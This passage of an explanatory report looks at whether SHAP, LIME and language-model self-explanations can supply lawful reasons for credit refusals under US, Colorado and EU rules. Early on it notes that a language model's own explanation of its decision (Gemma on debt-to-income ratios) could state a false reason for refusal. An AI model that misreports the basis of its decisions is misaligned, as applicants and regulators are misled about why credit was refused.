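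The choice of SHAP method could also lead a lender to break the rules. Conditional SHAP can give a nonzero value to a feature the model never uses, and naming that feature would break the rule that reasons must relate only to factors the system actually scored. Even interventional SHAP can give a decisive feature a value of zero, as in the urgency example by Létoffé and colleagues, so a lender that relied only on the SHAP ranking might leave out a principal reason.

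LIME is further from the two accepted methods because, for text, it compares a document with shortened versions of itself, not with other applicants. It might still identify the right factors, but the lender would need separate evidence that it did.

A language model's explanation of its own decision isn't a safe substitute, as Gemma's answer about debt-to-income ratios showed. A lender could shorten that answer to "debt-to-income ratio", because lenders don't have to explain how a factor counted. But if the ratio had helped the applicant, it would still be a false reason for refusal.

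### Two circulars that the CFPB withdrew

The CFPB concluded in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons for adverse action. A lender can't defend itself by saying it doesn't understand its own model. The duty to give reasons also extends to existing accounts, because closing an account, worsening its terms or refusing to raise a credit limit can count as adverse action.

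In an endnote, the CFPB described post-hoc explanations as approximations and said that lenders must be able to validate their accuracy, which might not be possible for less interpretable models. It didn't prohibit SHAP or LIME, but it put the burden of proof on the lender. Not all such explanations are approximations, since TreeSHAP can compute interventional values exactly. But a lender could validate the arithmetic and still not know whether the resulting list contains the principal reasons.

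Lenders often use a sample form with a checklist of common reasons. In the 2023 circular, the CFPB said they must not tick the nearest reason if it doesn't describe the real factor. If an algorithm refuses someone credit because of their profession, for example, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably be unlawful. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop would probably have to give more detail than "purchasing history", such as the type of shop.

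This matters for text because lenders can classify the short descriptions on card payments. The circular cites a 2008 complaint by the Federal Trade Commission, another federal regulator, alleging that the lender CompuCredit reduced credit limits partly because customers paid businesses such as pawn shops and nightclubs. If a text classifier sorted payments into such categories, a reason code that grouped them all under "account activity" would hide which one mattered. Grouping related features can make an explanation clearer, but the CFPB's examples suggest that broad groups may make it too vague.

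The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). They were among 67 guidance documents withdrawn that day, according to NCLC (2025), a publisher of guides for consumer lawyers. The agency gave general reasons for the whole list. It wanted to issue guidance only where necessary and where it would reduce compliance burdens, it was cutting back enforcement, and it didn't think anyone's reliance on the guidance justified keeping it. It said the withdrawal wasn't necessarily final, but that it would not enforce or rely on the documents while reviewing them.

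The withdrawal didn't change the Act, Regulation B or the official interpretation. The CFPB had presented the circulars as policy statements that created no legal duties of their own, and much of their reasoning rests on rules that remain in force. NCLC explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in consumer cases. A court might find the circulars' reasoning persuasive, but a lender faces less risk of enforcement by the CFPB than it did in 2023. State attorneys general and other federal regulators can also enforce consumer credit laws.

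The CFPB has since amended Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of them to the duty to give reasons. One removes the "effects test", which could make a neutral-looking practice unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group. Without that test, applicants who suspect discrimination may depend more on learning which factors the lender used, so inaccurate reasons could harm them more.

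### What bank supervisors look for

Bank supervisors want to know whether a bank understands and controls its models, which is a different question from why it refused one customer. On April 17, 2026, three federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7, with SR 26-2. The cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), says the new guidance should matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

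The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* mentions "interpretability measures" only once. It lists them, along with comparisons with other models, as possible ways to assess a model's design when examining its theory is less practical. A bank could presumably offer SHAP results or a list of linear weights as evidence. The guidance doesn't specify how faithful the measures must be, and it calls for more rigorous review of models that matter more to the bank.

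The guidance treats complexity as one source of risk, which is some reason to prefer simpler models. But it excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. It might therefore not cover a keyword rule that staff wrote by hand, even though it would cover a logistic regression with the same keywords. The handwritten rule could still make serious mistakes, as Rule B does with "card stolen, not lost".

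The guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions with some independence), but it covers other AI models. It therefore seems to cover a BERT classifier that only assigns labels, but probably not a large language model prompted to do the same job. If so, a bank could leave the guidance's scope by switching to a less readable model, though it would still have to manage the risk and meet all its other legal duties.

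SR 26-2 isn't binding, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. A bank that buys a model should still understand and test it, even if the supplier keeps the code secret. Banks therefore have a reason to ask suppliers for more than a product label such as "SHAP explanations included".

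On November 4, 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced a framework for its examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the OCC's term for what most people call AI. The OCC explains in the framework that it is more applicable to generative and agentic systems, and that its uses include credit decisions.

The OCC suggests classifying systems by their possible consequences, their independence and the amount of human oversight, rather than by their sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can make payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. By this standard, being simple does not automatically make a model suitable for high-stakes work.

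Explainability is one of the factors a bank could consider when it classifies a system, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The law firm also notes that the framework leaves existing legal duties unchanged and states that opaque systems may make outcomes harder to explain. But the framework sets no enforceable standards, so an examiner has no fixed test for whether a SHAP explanation is good enough.

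*Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports criticism of this approach from Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation. The group argues that the framework doesn't deal with models that reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, and leaves banks to decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending. It also says that the OCC fails to make boards and senior managers ultimately responsible for AI risks, and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

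The complaint about inconsistency has some support. The OCC doesn't require banks to define a separate appetite for AI risk, but Morrison Foerster's summary lists this as something a board may do. The complaint about unexplained refusals needs more qualification, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act already gives every refused applicant a right to specific reasons. However, the framework lacks a way to check that those reasons are true. Better Markets has separately called for independent audits of lending models, which would help with this more than another general promise of an explanation.

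### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Colorado's new AI law regulates the process around a decision more closely than the reasons for it. The governor signed it on May 14, 2026, to replace the state's earlier AI Act. It covers automated systems that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, although as of May a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could still delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

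The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* covers decisions that deny, end or materially reduce a consumer's access to a service, among other harms. Before the decision, a company must tell people that it uses an automated decision-making system. If the result is unfavourable, the company has 30 days to describe, in plain language, the decision and the system's role in it. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* explains that the company must also offer a simple way to request more information, including the system's name, version and developer.

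A SHAP chart probably wouldn't satisfy this duty. It shows how a score divides among features, but not whether the score decided the case or an employee did with its help. A company could meet the requirement for a plain-language description without calculating any attributions, whether it used logistic regression or a transformer. But the state attorney general has to clarify what companies must disclose, and those rules may require more detail than the outline of the law does.

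Consumers also gain rights that could be more useful than an attribution. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* summary lists rights to request personal data that the system used, correct factual errors in it and ask for meaningful human review. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), this means banks must show customers all the data that AI used to refuse a loan or a new account. The National Law Review notes that the reviewer must be trained and have authority to overrule the system. Fines can reach $20,000 per violation, but only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a consumer who receives a poor explanation can't sue under it.

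The right to correct data is harder to apply to text. A borrower can correct a record that wrongly shows three missed payments, but it is less clear whether they could challenge a high risk score as a factual error if a classifier gave that score to an accurate loan description. The right to human review would then be more useful. Colorado's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, and specify when a company may decline a request for review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

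### European Union law

Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The right covers at least decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects.

The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused CK a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result from the personal data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed account of every step in the computation would not be enough.

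The judgment therefore gives simple models less of an advantage than might be expected. A bank couldn't satisfy the court by printing 10,000 word weights, even though they would describe a linear classifier perfectly. A SHAP chart is shorter but might not be intelligible either, as some of the experts in *The explanation dialogues* found.

The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual question, so an institution can answer it better by changing the data and rerunning the model than by relying on SHAP. An institution that believes the information contains trade secrets must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

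Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since November 20, 2026, deals with loans. When a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, consumers can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their own view and request a review. Unlike the GDPR right, this one applies even when the decision isn't fully automated, so a lender can't avoid it by having an employee approve the result. The lender could use SHAP to prepare its explanation, but a list of attributions would leave out the risks of the processing and might not make its effect on the decision clear.

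Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a broader right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on certain high-risk AI systems and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The high-risk list includes systems that assess creditworthiness, but that entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so a bank's classifier for fraud reports would probably not count as high-risk on this ground.

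Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the Consumer Credit Directive and the GDPR are likely to matter more for most consumer loans. The AI Act originally set a start date of August 2, 2026 for Article 86. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules it depends on, so an institution should check which date now applies.

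### Explanations that help people challenge a decision

A truthful explanation may still not help someone contest a decision. The CFPB wrote in its 2022 circular that the US duty to give reasons is meant to protect and educate consumers. Lenders who must explain their decisions have less freedom to discriminate, and applicants who know the reasons can correct mistakes or improve their credit. But a lender does not have to explain how a factor counted, so a notice can comply with the rules and still do little to help an applicant improve their credit.

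What a refused applicant needs to know depends on what went wrong. If the lender's records are false, the most useful disclosure is the data itself. A SHAP value can direct the applicant to the record that counted most, but it can't show that the record is wrong. In the United States, the applicant's rights can also depend on how the lender got the information. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of rental history.

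If a classifier gets a text wrong, the person affected needs to know which passage influenced the result and how the classifier processed it. Suppose a bank uses Rule B and rejects a claim from a customer who wrote "card stolen, not lost". The SHAP values show that "not" counted against the claim, so the customer can reply that "not" referred to "lost". The attributions are useful because the message is short and the words are readable, but they don't show whether removing "not lost" would have changed the result. An employee who reads the original message could correct the mistake without seeing any attributions.

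A classifier that works as intended but uses an unfair criterion is harder to challenge. According to PYMNTS, the Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can serve as proxies in unfair lending. An explanation given to one applicant may show that the lender used such a record, but not how the model treats other groups of applicants. A regulator or independent auditor needs access to the model and to many decisions to find that out. An auditor can read a sparse linear model directly, while a forest or transformer needs more testing.
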